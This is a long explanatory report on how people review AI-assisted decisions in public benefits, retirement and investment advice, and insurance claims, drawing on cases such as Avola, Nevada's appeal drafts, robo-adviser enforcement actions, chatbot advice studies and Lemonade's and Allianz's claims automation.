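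### The caseworkers who use Avola

Another Dutch city uses Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility to an applicant's data. Legal experts check the rules, and a caseworker makes every decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the city's public register of algorithms, which lists Avola as high risk. The EU's AI Act may not cover Avola, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people.

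The register emphasizes that the caseworker has the final say but doesn't describe caseworkers' working conditions. A participant from a civil society group suggested that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify any decision that differs from Avola's result to quality-control staff.

In its internal assessment, the city acknowledges that errors happen but gives no error rate, describing them as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it." Without a count, outsiders can't tell whether errors are rare or the city isn't finding them. The city could at least publish how often caseworkers depart from the software's result. In Poland's job centers, that figure showed that clerks rarely changed the software's result.

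Complaints may not reveal the missing errors, because the city sends each one to the caseworker responsible for the case, and it is unclear whether anyone looks for patterns across them. If Avola applied a rule about student income incorrectly, ten caseworkers could each correct one decision after a complaint while the error continued to affect students who didn't complain.

De Troya and colleagues worked out these possible failures with eight participants and did not observe any actual harms. They found no evidence that Avola violated anyone's rights, and they did not watch caseworkers use it. The study is therefore better evidence of what the public can't find out about the system than of how well it works.

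### Flagged claims in the UK

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes or no work. An advance helps someone waiting for a first payment. The department has defended the system by pointing out that a person always makes the final decision on a flagged claim.

The department's internal fairness analysis, which became public in December 2024, found statistically significant differences by age, nationality, marital status and disability status in how the system selected people. The department considered continued use reasonable and proportionate. But the analysis had not covered race, sex or religion, so it couldn't rule out other differences.

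Human review after the flag doesn't remove this bias. Suppose the software wrongly flags 6% of applicants in one group and 2% in another, and staff correctly clear all of them. People in the first group are still three times as likely to face questions and a delay, and even a week's delay matters to someone with no money for food.

An older system for housing benefit shows how large this burden can be. Figures that emerged in 2024 showed that about two thirds of the claims it had flagged as high risk over three years were valid, so about 200,000 people were checked unnecessarily. Staff who cleared those claims did their job, but each check took their time and made someone prove again that they qualified.

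### Draft rulings on Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada planned to use AI in unemployment appeals, which people usually file to correct an earlier error. In 2024, the state agreed to pay Google about $1.4 million for a system that uses a language model to read the hearing transcript and draft a ruling. A human referee reviews the draft before the state issues the ruling. Officials wanted to reduce a backlog and hoped to cut the time to write a ruling from hours to minutes.

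Using the model to save time is reasonable if the referee heard the testimony, has already reached a view and uses the model only to write it down. It is riskier if the referee reads the draft before reaching a view. For example, a worker might testify that a manager had approved an absence, but the draft might state that the worker was absent without permission. To find the mistake, the referee has to remember the testimony or go back to the transcript.

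A missed error could also be hard to correct later. Nevada's courts generally accept the referee's findings of fact and review only whether the law was applied properly. If the referee signs a draft that contains a false fact, a judge may have to treat that fact as a human finding. The state could reduce this risk by having referees record their main findings before they see the draft, and by linking each fact in the draft to the relevant part of the transcript.

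### Food aid and Medicaid in 2026

In the newer US systems, staff generally keep the final decision. Michigan's food-aid software, MiCARA, leaves it to an eligibility specialist, which is a clear improvement on MiDAS. But if a flag leads the specialist to ask for another document, a family that doesn't reply in time can lose its food aid. As with MiDAS, the agency would be treating a missing reply as a reason to act, even though the family may never have seen the letter.

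Michigan could check for this by following a random sample of flagged applications to the end and contacting families who were denied for missing paperwork to find out whether they had qualified.

Medicaid will soon involve many more decisions of this kind. The 2025 tax and spending law requires many adults covered by the program's expansion to show 80 hours a month of work or other approved activity, or enough income. The rule is due to apply in most of the affected states by January 2027. States must first try to confirm that a person meets the requirement from data they already have. If they can't, the person has 30 days to respond before losing coverage.

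Wage records that show only quarterly totals could bring back the averaging problem. A person can meet the requirement with a monthly income of $580, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage. Someone whose only earnings in a quarter are $900 from a job started in March has met it for March, but software that averages the total would calculate $300 a month and mark them as falling short. A caseworker who sees only the average has no reason to question that result, but could correct it quickly with the March payslip.

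AI could also help people respond in time. Missed responses led to many of the default findings in Michigan, and the California health plan's program addresses the same problem by reminding members about Medicaid paperwork. A person could then call the members the program failed to reach, before their coverage ends.

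## Retirement and investment advice

In retirement and investment advice, the last person to check an AI recommendation may be a licensed adviser or only the client. Three arrangements are common.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | Who checks it | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser uses AI | Reads documents, runs projections, drafts recommendations | The adviser, then the client | The adviser's firm |
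| An automated adviser invests | Chooses and adjusts investments within limits the client has agreed to | The firm's staff, across many accounts | The firm |
| A client consults a general chatbot alone | Answers whatever the client asks | The client | In practice, usually only the client |

### Advisers who use AI

Associates at Mission Wealth, the California firm from the start of this report, used to type in dozens of investments by hand from a client's statement. Cohen reports that AI now reads the statement in seconds. If it misses an investment, the error is easy to catch because the totals won't match. For example, the statement might show $812,000 while the extracted investments add up to $782,000. A wrong purchase price is harder to notice because it leaves the total unchanged, but it could make the adviser badly misjudge the tax on a sale.

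In the United States, investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty under a 1940 law. Their advice must rest on a reasonable understanding of the client's situation, and they must not put their own interests ahead of the client's. The duty normally lasts as long as the relationship. Using software doesn't transfer this duty to the software company, so an adviser who passes on the software's recommendation without understanding it takes a legal risk.

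Brokers, who are paid to carry out trades and sell products, follow a separate rule called Regulation Best Interest, in force since June 2020. When recommending something to a retail customer, a broker must act in the customer's best interest, take reasonable care and deal with conflicts of interest. The duty generally applies only at the time of the recommendation, so a broker who sells someone an annuity usually doesn't have to check two years later whether it still suits them, while an adviser who manages the same person's savings usually does.

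US regulators have mostly applied these existing duties to AI. In June 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behavior. FINRA, which oversees brokers, told firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Its 2026 oversight report lists AI agents acting without a person's approval as a risk for firms to consider.

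### What employers owe under ERISA

Many Americans save for retirement through a plan at work, such as a 401(k). ERISA, the federal law that also governs employers' health plans, requires the people who run a retirement plan to act prudently and solely in the interest of its members. Those who breach this duty can be personally liable for the plan's losses. In 2015, the Supreme Court confirmed that the duty includes continuing to monitor the plan's investments and removing any that become unsuitable.

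An employer can appoint an automated adviser to manage workers' accounts. If the appointment is done properly, the adviser is responsible for individual investment decisions, and the employer is responsible for choosing and monitoring the adviser. The employer can monitor the adviser without reviewing every account. For example, it could ask how many workers over 60 have more than 80% of their savings in stocks, and why.

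Since 2006, the law has allowed a firm that earns more from some funds than others to advise a plan's members if the advice comes from a computer model that an independent expert has certified as unbiased. An independent auditor must also check the arrangement every year. People therefore check the model rather than each recommendation, which suits errors that are hard to see in a single case.

ERISA's protection is weaker for a one-time decision, such as whether to move savings out of a 401(k) when leaving a job. Under a 1975 test, a person who gives advice generally becomes a fiduciary only if they give it regularly. A 2024 Labor Department rule would have covered more one-time advice, but federal courts in Texas blocked it before it took effect. General information and sample portfolios usually count as education rather than advice, so an employer's chatbot that explains how bonds work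 creates less legal risk than one that tells a worker which fund to buy.

### Automated advisers

An automated adviser, often called a robo-adviser, asks a client about their age, goals and willingness to take risk, and then picks a portfolio. Suppose the client agrees to hold 60% in stocks. If rising prices push that share to 66%, the software sells some stocks and buys bonds without asking the client. The firm's staff supervise the software but don't approve each trade, an arrangement known as human-on-the-loop oversight.

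*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for Britain's financial regulator, describes the same change as a move from "approver" to "observer". The client of an automated adviser is also an observer, but can see little of what matters.

In the US, firms that offer automated investment advice are generally registered investment advisers and owe clients the same fiduciary duty as a human adviser. A 2022 SEC case involved a problem that clients could not have been expected to catch. Companies in the Charles Schwab group agreed to pay $187 million over a robo-adviser they advertised as having no advisory fee. The SEC found that the robo-adviser put a significant part of clients' money in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. The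 companies did not admit or deny the findings.

In 2023, the robo-adviser Betterment agreed to pay $9 million over its tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments that have fallen in value to reduce a client's tax. Betterment had begun checking some accounts every second day instead of daily without properly telling clients, and coding errors stopped the feature from working fully for others. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or roughly $160 each. To detect either problem, a client would have had to notice that a sale had not happened, so someone had to examine the system across thousands of accounts.

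In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that automated advisers can improve people's financial decisions, but note that people have adopted them much more slowly than chatbots. This may be because automated advisers offer less conversation and emotional support.

### Guidance, targeted support and advice in the UK

The UK sorts help with pensions and investments into three kinds. The examples in this table are invented.

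| | What a firm offers | Example | Does the firm need permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Facts and options, without a personal recommendation | "You can usually take a quarter of your pension tax-free." | Generally not |
| Targeted support | A suggestion designed for people with similar characteristics | "People who withdraw this much at your age often run out. Consider taking less." | Yes |
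| Advice | A recommendation based on one person's circumstances | "Reduce your withdrawals to £900 a month and move £20,000 into this fund." | Yes |

Targeted support is new, and its rules were due to take effect on April 6, 2026. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), created it because only about 9% of adults receive regulated advice each year. The FCA's *PS25/22* estimates that the existing markets for advice and guidance serve 23 million people poorly. A firm may offer targeted support only if it has reasonable grounds to expect that the client will be better off with it than without it, according to Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025).

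A general chatbot can produce something that resembles what the third row of the table describes without being regulated. In its March 2026 perimeter report, which explains the limits of what it regulates, the FCA states that people who use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude are not receiving regulated advice. They therefore can't take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman or claim from the national compensation scheme. A language model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls under the FCA's rules.

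Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this position deserves serious scrutiny. The objection has some force, because a client who types in their age, savings and debts may get the same recommendation from a general chatbot as from a specialized one. Regulated firms similarly complained to Mills that the rules stop them from offering support as personal as that of unregulated AI platforms. The difference in treatment is real, although these firms also have an interest in limiting this competition.

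The FCA has so far preferred to inform consumers. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported in October that the regulator would not push for new legislation. The same month, Jessica Rusu, a senior FCA official, asked chatbot providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA set no deadline. It was firmer with the companies it regulates, which remain responsible for the AI services they buy.

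In the US, a person or firm paid to advise people about securities, such as stocks and funds, generally has to register as an investment adviser, but publishers of general, impersonal commentary are exempt. A chatbot that answers questions about one person's savings doesn't fit easily into either group. Some of the most important retirement questions, such as when to start a public pension, aren't about securities, so even a human adviser can often answer them without registering.

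### Agents that can move money

The rules become harder to apply once AI can carry out its own recommendations. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (July 2025) told users not to automate stock trading or other investment transactions with the agent. By 2026, the online brokers Robinhood and Public were promoting services for AI agents.

Mills suggests that a bank would be liable if its own agent moved a customer's savings. If the customer brings their own agent, the customer might be responsible for the agent's choice of provider, and the provider for carrying out the transaction properly. For example, if the customer's agent misunderstood "growth" and moved £50,000 from a savings account into a risky fund, the fund company may have correctly carried out a valid instruction, so the customer could bear the loss.

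In an FCA survey of 5,026 UK consumers, 36% said they would definitely or probably use AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations. The share fell to 30% for AI that acts but asks permission each time, and to 20% for AI that acts on its own within preset goals. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy AI agents.

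### How good chatbots' advice is

Financial advice is hard to score because there is no single correct portfolio for, say, a 45-year-old with $80,000 in savings. Choukhmane and colleagues compared AI advice with standard economic theory about how people should save and spend over their lives. They asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice, and kept 952 of the responses. They then simulated people who follow the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 every year, through pay rises, layoffs and market crashes.

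Most people would do better by this theory's standards if they followed the advice. Nearly all the simulated savers had more than $10,000 set aside by age 30. Nearly all invested in stocks, mainly through diversified funds, and reduced their share of stocks after age 45. Results were similar for Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

The advice was worse at adjusting to events. It recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even for people with enough savings to avoid them, and too little spending for retirees. It also let portfolios drift as markets moved, a problem an automated adviser would normally correct. A more detailed prompt that mentioned lifetime planning fixed some of these problems but not the drift.

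The advice also differed by the gender of the person asking, which no client could notice from their own conversation. Simulated savers had about 5% more wealth at age 60 when the requests came from men rather than women. The model recommended a larger share of diversified stock funds to men. About two thirds of that difference came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the other third remained when the researchers changed only the stated gender in otherwise identical requests.

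A more direct test of reliability is to change one answer and measure how much the recommendation changes. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used data from 800 real US households that had answered the same question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009. The researchers gave seven AI models each household's 2007 finances twice, once with its 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer. The table shows how much the recommended share of stocks changed, in percentage points.

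| Model | When the household's risk answer changed | When the researchers repeated the same request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

For someone with $200,000, a 30-percentage-point change in stock allocation moves $60,000 in or out of stocks. The answer is too imprecise a measure of what the person wants to justify a change that large. In the full survey, 41% of households gave a different answer two years later. The 2008 financial crisis explains some of this, but in another survey with no crisis in between, about a third of people moved two or more points on a scale from 0 to 10 within six months.

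Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much weight an answer deserves. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth already predicted 21% of the variation. A standard formula for unreliable measurements then gives:

(0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

A change in the answer should therefore affect the advice about a third as much as it would if the answer were taken at face value. On this basis, the changes in the models' advice were 2.4 to 3.3 times too large. The estimate assumes that a model's response when told the answer is very reliable reflects the model's own standard for how advice should depend on a client's attitude to risk. The estimate doesn't show which portfolio is best.

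Warning the models that the answer was unreliable had the side effect of raising the share they recommended in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no risk at all. Asking one clarifying question worked much better. When the client corrected a mistaken answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the advice still changed when the client confirmed a real change. The researchers scripted the clients' replies, so real people may not correct themselves as reliably.

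Two other results are less useful here. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), human experts scored 77.2% on professional financial modeling tasks and GPT-5.4 scored 70.9%. The tasks were not client advice, though, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Cohen also mentions a finding that general-purpose AI tools failed 85% of investment tasks, but it comes from DeepVest, an AI investing company that benefits if people distrust general chatbots.

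### Human advisers' mistakes, costs and conflicts

Advisers often warn about AI. In *Hard to Spot and Impossible to Undo*, Blair (2026), a certified financial planner, argues that people need an accountable professional for complex retirement decisions that are hard to undo. Like Mission Wealth's account of the client who couldn't afford to retire, this argument comes from an interested party. Accountability is an advantage because a client has someone to complain about or sue, but it doesn't show that the advice is better.

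Another of Mission Wealth's examples is less convincing. A client asked AI whether to sell an investment after its price fell, and the adviser recommended buying more because it was "on sale". The adviser may have been right, but a lower price alone doesn't make an investment a bargain, and the example doesn't include what happened next.

Research on human advisers gives plenty of reasons for caution. Choukhmane and colleagues cite several of the main studies:

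- Mullainathan and colleagues (2012) sent trained actors with different portfolios to advisers. The advisers often encouraged chasing recent returns and pushed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a cheap, diversified portfolio.
- Linnainmaa and colleagues (2021) found that Canadian advisers traded too often, chased returns and bought expensive funds with their own money too. Many apparently believed in their bad advice, so removing conflicts of interest would not fix it.
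- Egan and colleagues (2019) found that 7% of US advisers had a record of misconduct, and that those advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again.

Human advice is also expensive. Many US advisers charge around 1% of a client's savings a year, which on $500,000 is $5,000 in the first year. If the investments earn 5% a year before the fee, the client has about $1.10 million after 20 years, compared with $1.33 million without the fee. An adviser who stops one panicked sale in a crash, or finds a large tax saving, could be worth the fee, but it is a lot to pay for a second opinion if the client's finances are simple.

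Comparisons of AI and human advice are hard to interpret because both could be wrong. Bakshi and colleagues cite research in which a language model's advice changed about three times as much with a client's stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice did. The AI may have overreacted, but the human advisers may also have adjusted too little, since other research they cite found that human advisers often give similar portfolios to quite different clients.

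### The client as overseer

A client using a chatbot has some of what meaningful review requires. They have complete authority over the decision, often have plenty of time, and know more about their own life than any adviser. But they may not know which facts matter or recognize a wrong tax rule, and they often can't tell what the chatbot assumed.

Surveys suggest that many clients know they should check AI advice but don't always intend to. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that 86% of UK adults aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it understood the need to check the sources an AI gives, yet 38% were happy to make an investment decision based only on its output. It also reports that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation if it went wrong. In the larger FCA survey, only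 40% knew they would have no formal route to compensation after using a general chatbot for investment advice.

Survey answers are weak evidence of whether people catch errors. Shaw and Nave (2026), whose work Mills cites, tested this with reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that they had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. People with the assistant were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when it was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The puzzles weren't about money. People may think harder about their pension than about a puzzle, but checking pension advice also takes more specialist knowledge.

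Correcting a client later can be difficult. Debt advisers told Mills about having to steer people back to a safer plan after a chatbot gave them wrong information. Mills points out that misinformation can keep influencing people even after a correction.

Little good evidence exists on how much money people lose by following AI advice. According to PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026), 19% of 2,000 US adults in a 2025 survey said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com, which ran the survey, is a platform for professional services and so has a reason to publicize such losses. Investments can also lose value after good advice, and there is no comparable figure for people who followed a human adviser or a friend.

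### When to claim Social Security

Choosing when to start Social Security, the US public pension, is a good test because the arithmetic is easy and the missing facts matter a lot. Someone who would get a full pension of $2,000 a month at 67 would get $1,400 if they claimed at 62 and $2,480 if they waited until 70.

Waiting from 67 to 70 means giving up 36 payments of $2,000, or $72,000. Each later payment is $480 larger, so it takes 150 months ($72,000 ÷ $480) to catch up, at age 82 and a half. The table shows the total received by different ages, ignoring inflation adjustments, investment returns and tax.

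| Starts at | Total by 75 | Total by 85 | Total by 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | $218,400 | $386,400 | $554,400 |
| 67 | $192,000 | $432,000 | $672,000 |
| 70 | $148,800 | $446,400 | $744,000 |

A chatbot can produce this table in seconds, and it might advise someone who expects to live to 85 to wait. But the break-even age depends on the assumptions, and would rise from 82 and a half to almost 85 if the person could invest the earlier payments at 2% a year above inflation. Comparing the break-even age with life expectancy also leaves out the value of a larger pension for life as insurance against running out of money at 95. That insurance may be worth having even for someone who will probably die earlier.

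The client's circumstances can change the answer completely:

- **Health.** Someone with a serious heart condition may have little chance of reaching 82 and a half. A client who asks only about "the best age to claim" may never mention it.
- **A spouse who needs the pension now.** A 67-year-old spouse with no pension of their own could get up to $1,000 a month, but only once the worker claims. Waiting three years then costs the couple another $36,000, and the break-even point moves to when the worker would be 88 years and 9 months old.
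- **A spouse who may live longer.** A widow or widower can generally receive the larger of the two pensions. If the worker waited until 70, that could be $2,480 a month, but it would be at most $1,650 if the worker claimed at 62. For some couples, the younger spouse's health is therefore more important than the worker's.
- **Debts.** Someone who owes $15,000 on a credit card at 22% pays about $3,300 a year in interest. Claiming earlier to clear the debt could be better than waiting.
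- **Work.** A person who claims at 62 and still earns $50,000 a year would have about $12,760 of their $16,800 pension withheld in 2026. The government raises later payments to make up for this, but the client wouldn't have the income they expected.
- **Other pensions.** Until recently, two rules reduced Social Security for many retired teachers and other public workers. Congress repealed them in January 2025, so a chatbot that relies on older text could give these people figures that are far too low.

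An adviser should ask about all of these before mentioning an age. It also helps to ask whether the client was ever married for at least ten years, which can give them a claim on a former spouse's record, and what they would live on while waiting. If they would draw on a retirement account, the adviser has to work out the tax on the withdrawals.

A chatbot could ask the same questions, and the results with clarifying questions suggest that it should. A client can prompt it to do so by asking, "What facts about me would change your answer?" A chatbot may give a confident answer without asking, but a rushed human adviser could make the same mistake. An adviser who charges a percentage of savings also has a reason to prefer that the client claim benefits early and leave their investments untouched.

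Claiming early is harder to undo than waiting. Someone who claims early can withdraw the application within 12 months, but only once, and they must repay everything they and their family received. After that, they can suspend payments at 67 and earn increases until 70, but this recovers only part of what they lost. Someone who waits can usually change their mind the following month. A client who can afford to wait and isn't sure whether a chatbot has missed something therefore has good reason to delay claiming until they have checked.

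The client can check the basic figures of $1,400, $2,000 and $2,480 for free, without relying on the chatbot or an adviser. Their Social Security statement estimates the monthly payment at each claiming age.

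## Why firms delegate decisions to AI and why they hold back

Checking a chatbot's pension figures takes a client an hour of their own time, but a firm pays employees for every check of its software, and a large insurer may have millions of cases a year. Firms explain why they do or don't automate in annual reports, calls with investors and articles on their websites. They tend to emphasize costs to investors, and speed and trust to customers.

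### Lower cost per claim

Lemonade is a US insurer that sells renters, home, car and pet insurance through chatbots. It reported in its *2025 Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, that it automates roughly 55% of claims. In 2020, its claims bot handled about a third of claims without human involvement, according to an earlier filing quoted in Claims Journal's *Lemonade’s Tweet About AI-Driven Fraud Detection Sparks Public Relations Crisis* (2021).

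Lemonade says it has cut the cost of handling a pet insurance claim from $65 to $14. Adding the $25 human review from the earlier invented example would almost triple that cost. Automation may not explain the whole saving, because the pet business also grew more than 35-fold, which spreads fixed costs over many more claims.

Across all its products, Lemonade spent 7% of premiums on handling claims in the third quarter of 2025, down from 13% three years earlier. Insurance Business' *Lemonade reports record Q3 growth and path toward profitability* compares the 7% with about 9% at many larger insurers. In its letter to shareholders, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q3 Net Loss of $37.5 Million* (2025), the company called claims handling a "near fixed expense", meaning it hardly grows when claims do. By the second quarter of 2026 the share had fallen to 5%, according to Lemonade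 (2026). Higher prices would also lower this share, even if each claim cost the same to handle.

On an earnings call, Lemonade (2025) reported that it had fewer claims adjusters than three years before, although claims had grown two and a half times. More automation can't fully explain this. Suppose the company automated a third of claims at the start of the period and 55% at the end. Staff would have gone from handling 67 of every 100 claims to about 112 of every 250, so each adjuster would now handle at least two thirds more claims than before. Better tools may make this possible, since the software gathers much of the information first, but adjusters may also be spending less time on the claims that most need a person.

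Lemonade has a strong incentive to impress investors because it has never made an annual profit. Its quarterly loss grew from about $37.5 million to $43.7 million in a year (Hemenway, 2026, *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3*). The savings on claims handling seem real, but they haven't yet made the company profitable.

Handling costs are also small compared with the claims themselves. Lemonade's were 7% of premiums, $2 less per $100 than a typical large insurer's. Claims cost it roughly $60 per $100, so paying 3 or 4% less in claims would have saved as much. Lemonade argues that it has less reason than its competitors to refuse valid claims because it donates some of the leftover money to charity. This weakens the incentive only slightly, because the board decides whether to donate anything, and donations since 2017 total just over $12 million, compared with revenue of $738 million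 in 2025 alone.

### Faster payment

Allianz, one of the world's largest insurers, uses AI agents in Australia to process small claims for food that spoiled during a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how one agent checks that the policy covers spoiled food, another looks for a matching storm in weather records, another checks for fraud and another calculates the payment. An employee then receives a summary and decides whether to pay. The agents take less than five minutes, and customers get their money within a day instead of several days.

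These are Allianz's own figures, but they suggest that human review is not the main cause of delay, because the company cut the total time by 80% while still having a person make the decision. Most of the saving must have come from automating the checks and no longer making small claims wait behind claims for damaged houses.

Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company fully automated 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 and paid simple ones within a few hours. Customers whose claims go to staff may still wait as long as before, and a shorter average wait wouldn't show this.

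### Consistency and staff shortages

Two people with the same claim should get the same answer, but human reviewers often give different ones. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test at an insurance company in their 2021 book *Noise*. The typical difference between two underwriters pricing the same risk was 55%, while executives had expected about 10%. One customer might pay $9,500 and another $16,700 for identical cover.

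Software with fixed rules would remove this difference, to the benefit of the customer who would have paid more. It would also repeat any mistake in the rules, as Robodebt did. A firm that automates for consistency therefore needs separate evidence that the software's answers are right.

One reason insurers delegate decisions to AI is staffing. Bellizia, Cox and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Insurers’ Talent Models Ready for AI?* that in many functions a large share of the workforce is close to retirement. They work for Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice to insurers. At Allianz, storms bring thousands of claims at once, and it would be wasteful to employ enough people all year to handle the worst week.

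But automation can also make a shortage of experts worse. Bellizia and colleagues imagine an underwriter who now reviews 200 straightforward applications a month but would see only 10 or 15 difficult ones after automation. New underwriters would then lose the routine work that taught them judgment. The consultants suggest training staff on simulations, as nuclear plants do for emergencies that operators may never face.

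### People who cannot afford an adviser

An adviser who charges 1% a year earns $100 from a client with $10,000, which pays for little of the adviser's time. In September 2024, the US fund company Vanguard cut the minimum investment for its automated adviser from $3,000 to $100. Its service with human advisers required $50,000. Access to human advice at Vanguard therefore depended on how much money a client had to invest, rather than on how hard or risky the client's decisions were.

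Vanguard earns fees on the money it manages, so it gains from reaching more people. Still, reaching more people is probably the best reason for delegating to AI, because many of these clients would otherwise get no advice. This reason doesn't apply to insurance claims, because customers' premiums already pay for someone to handle claims properly.

### What firms keep for people

| Firm and service | What the software does | What people decide |
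|---|---|---|
| Lemonade | Handles about 55% of claims from start to finish | Claims that the bot isn't authorized to settle or that raise concerns |
| Allianz, German pet insurance | Handles 49.7% of claims from start to finish | Claims where the software is uncertain |
| Allianz, Australian food spoilage | Checks the claim and calculates a payment | Whether to pay, at least at the launch in 2025 |
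| Mission Wealth | Reads statements and analyzes portfolios | What to recommend to the client |

Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, described the human in the loop as a principle "across all our AI applications" and said of the Australian project that "payout decisions are never automated". Yet half of Allianz's German pet claims go through without an employee's approval. The apparent conflict seems to arise from how Allianz defines human-in-the-loop oversight, as designated people monitoring the AI and being able to intervene, which this report calls a human on the loop. For Australia, the same account mentions only potential rejections going to claims handlers, so it is unclear whether a person still approves every payment there.

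AI suppliers have their own reasons to describe a customer's use of AI differently than the customer does. Otera's *Allianz Partners transforms claims, targeting €300M in profit uplift* advertises AI agents that settle claims for Allianz's travel and assistance business "autonomously", with only a small number of complex cases reaching a specialist. Allianz promises that for another tool, Insurance Copilot, skilled professionals must make decisions on coverage and payouts. Both descriptions could be accurate because the products are different, but Otera is selling savings to other insurers, while Allianz wants its policyholders to trust it.

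### Legal liability and liability insurance

In its annual report, Lemonade warns that its AI could lead it to deny claims incorrectly and that it could face liability if it used AI without enough oversight. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Lemonade thinks these problems are.

Lemonade also mentions the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026 and which extends strict liability to AI. It mainly covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so someone whose insurer wrongly refused a claim would usually have to rely on the insurance contract.

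Advisers and insurers can buy professional liability cover for their own mistakes, but some policies now exclude AI. In 2025, the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. The insurance data company Verisk prepared narrower exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026 in general liability policies, which mostly cover injuries and property damage.

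It is unclear how many firms have accepted such terms. If an exclusion covers any use of AI, having a person approve each decision doesn't restore the cover, so the firm has a reason to use less AI but no extra reason to review its output well. An insurer could instead charge less to firms that measure how often their reviewers catch errors. That would reward better review if the insurer checked the measurements.

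### What regulators expect of insurers

The main US guidance is a model bulletin that the NAIC, the state insurance commissioners' association, adopted in December 2023. Many states have since issued their own versions. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written program for managing their AI systems, and existing law still applies to decisions made with AI. Insurers should match their controls to the risk to consumers, considering factors such as how far people are involved in the final decision. Counting human involvement is sensible if it is real, but an insurer could use a nominal reviewer to justify weaker controls.

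In August 2025 the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion on uses of AI that the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk, including most claims decisions. EIOPA expects human oversight, record-keeping and fair treatment in proportion to the risk. The opinion interprets existing insurance law and doesn't give customers a new right to have a person decide.

In the UK, the FCA requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably, whatever technology they use. Senior managers can also be held personally accountable for failures in the areas they run, so they have a reason to ask how the software works. However, the rules don't require a person to look at each claim.

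Some firms present regulation as the main obstacle. A blog post by SAS, which sells AI and AI governance software, quotes Adolfo Lopez of JPMorgan Chase: "The technology is there. But it's the regulations that constrain us." Allianz, however, automates half of its German pet claims under some of the world's strictest data protection law, which suggests that regulation does not prevent automation in general. Rules do more to limit automatic refusals and decisions that use health data. In its annual report, for example, Lemonade calls the AI Act's duties for health and life insurance "onerous" and warns that they may affect its ability to offer those products in the EU.

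### Errors that are costly to undo

A claims handler who decides 40 claims a day and misreads a rule might get 2% of them wrong, or 24 in 30 working days. Software with the same error rate that decides 5,000 claims a day would get 3,000 wrong in that time. Bellizia and colleagues warn insurers about the delay between a flawed decision and its discovery. The firm then has to find everyone affected, reopen their claims and pay interest or compensation, which can cost far more than reviewing the claims in the first place.

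This helps explain why firms start with claims for spoiled food and vets' bills. If Allianz wrongly pays a A$500 claim, it loses at most A$500. Managers can accept many such errors before the losses outweigh the savings, but if an insurer wrongly refuses to cover an operation, paying later may not repair the harm.

AI suppliers' terms also give firms a reason to hold back, since OpenAI and Anthropic both require human review of many insurance decisions. These terms matter less to a firm that builds its own models. Lemonade, for example, uses OpenAI's technology for voice agents but describes its claims-processing AI as proprietary.

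### Lemonade and its reputation

In May 2021, the insurer Lemonade tweeted that its AI looked for "non-verbal cues" in the videos customers record when they make a claim. Many people took this to mean that software judged customers' honesty from their faces. Lemonade (2021) called the tweet poorly worded and said it used facial recognition to find people claiming under several identities, with human investigators reviewing the flagged claims. It also wrote, "We have never, and will never, let AI auto-reject claims", and gave as its reason that AI can be biased and unpredictable.

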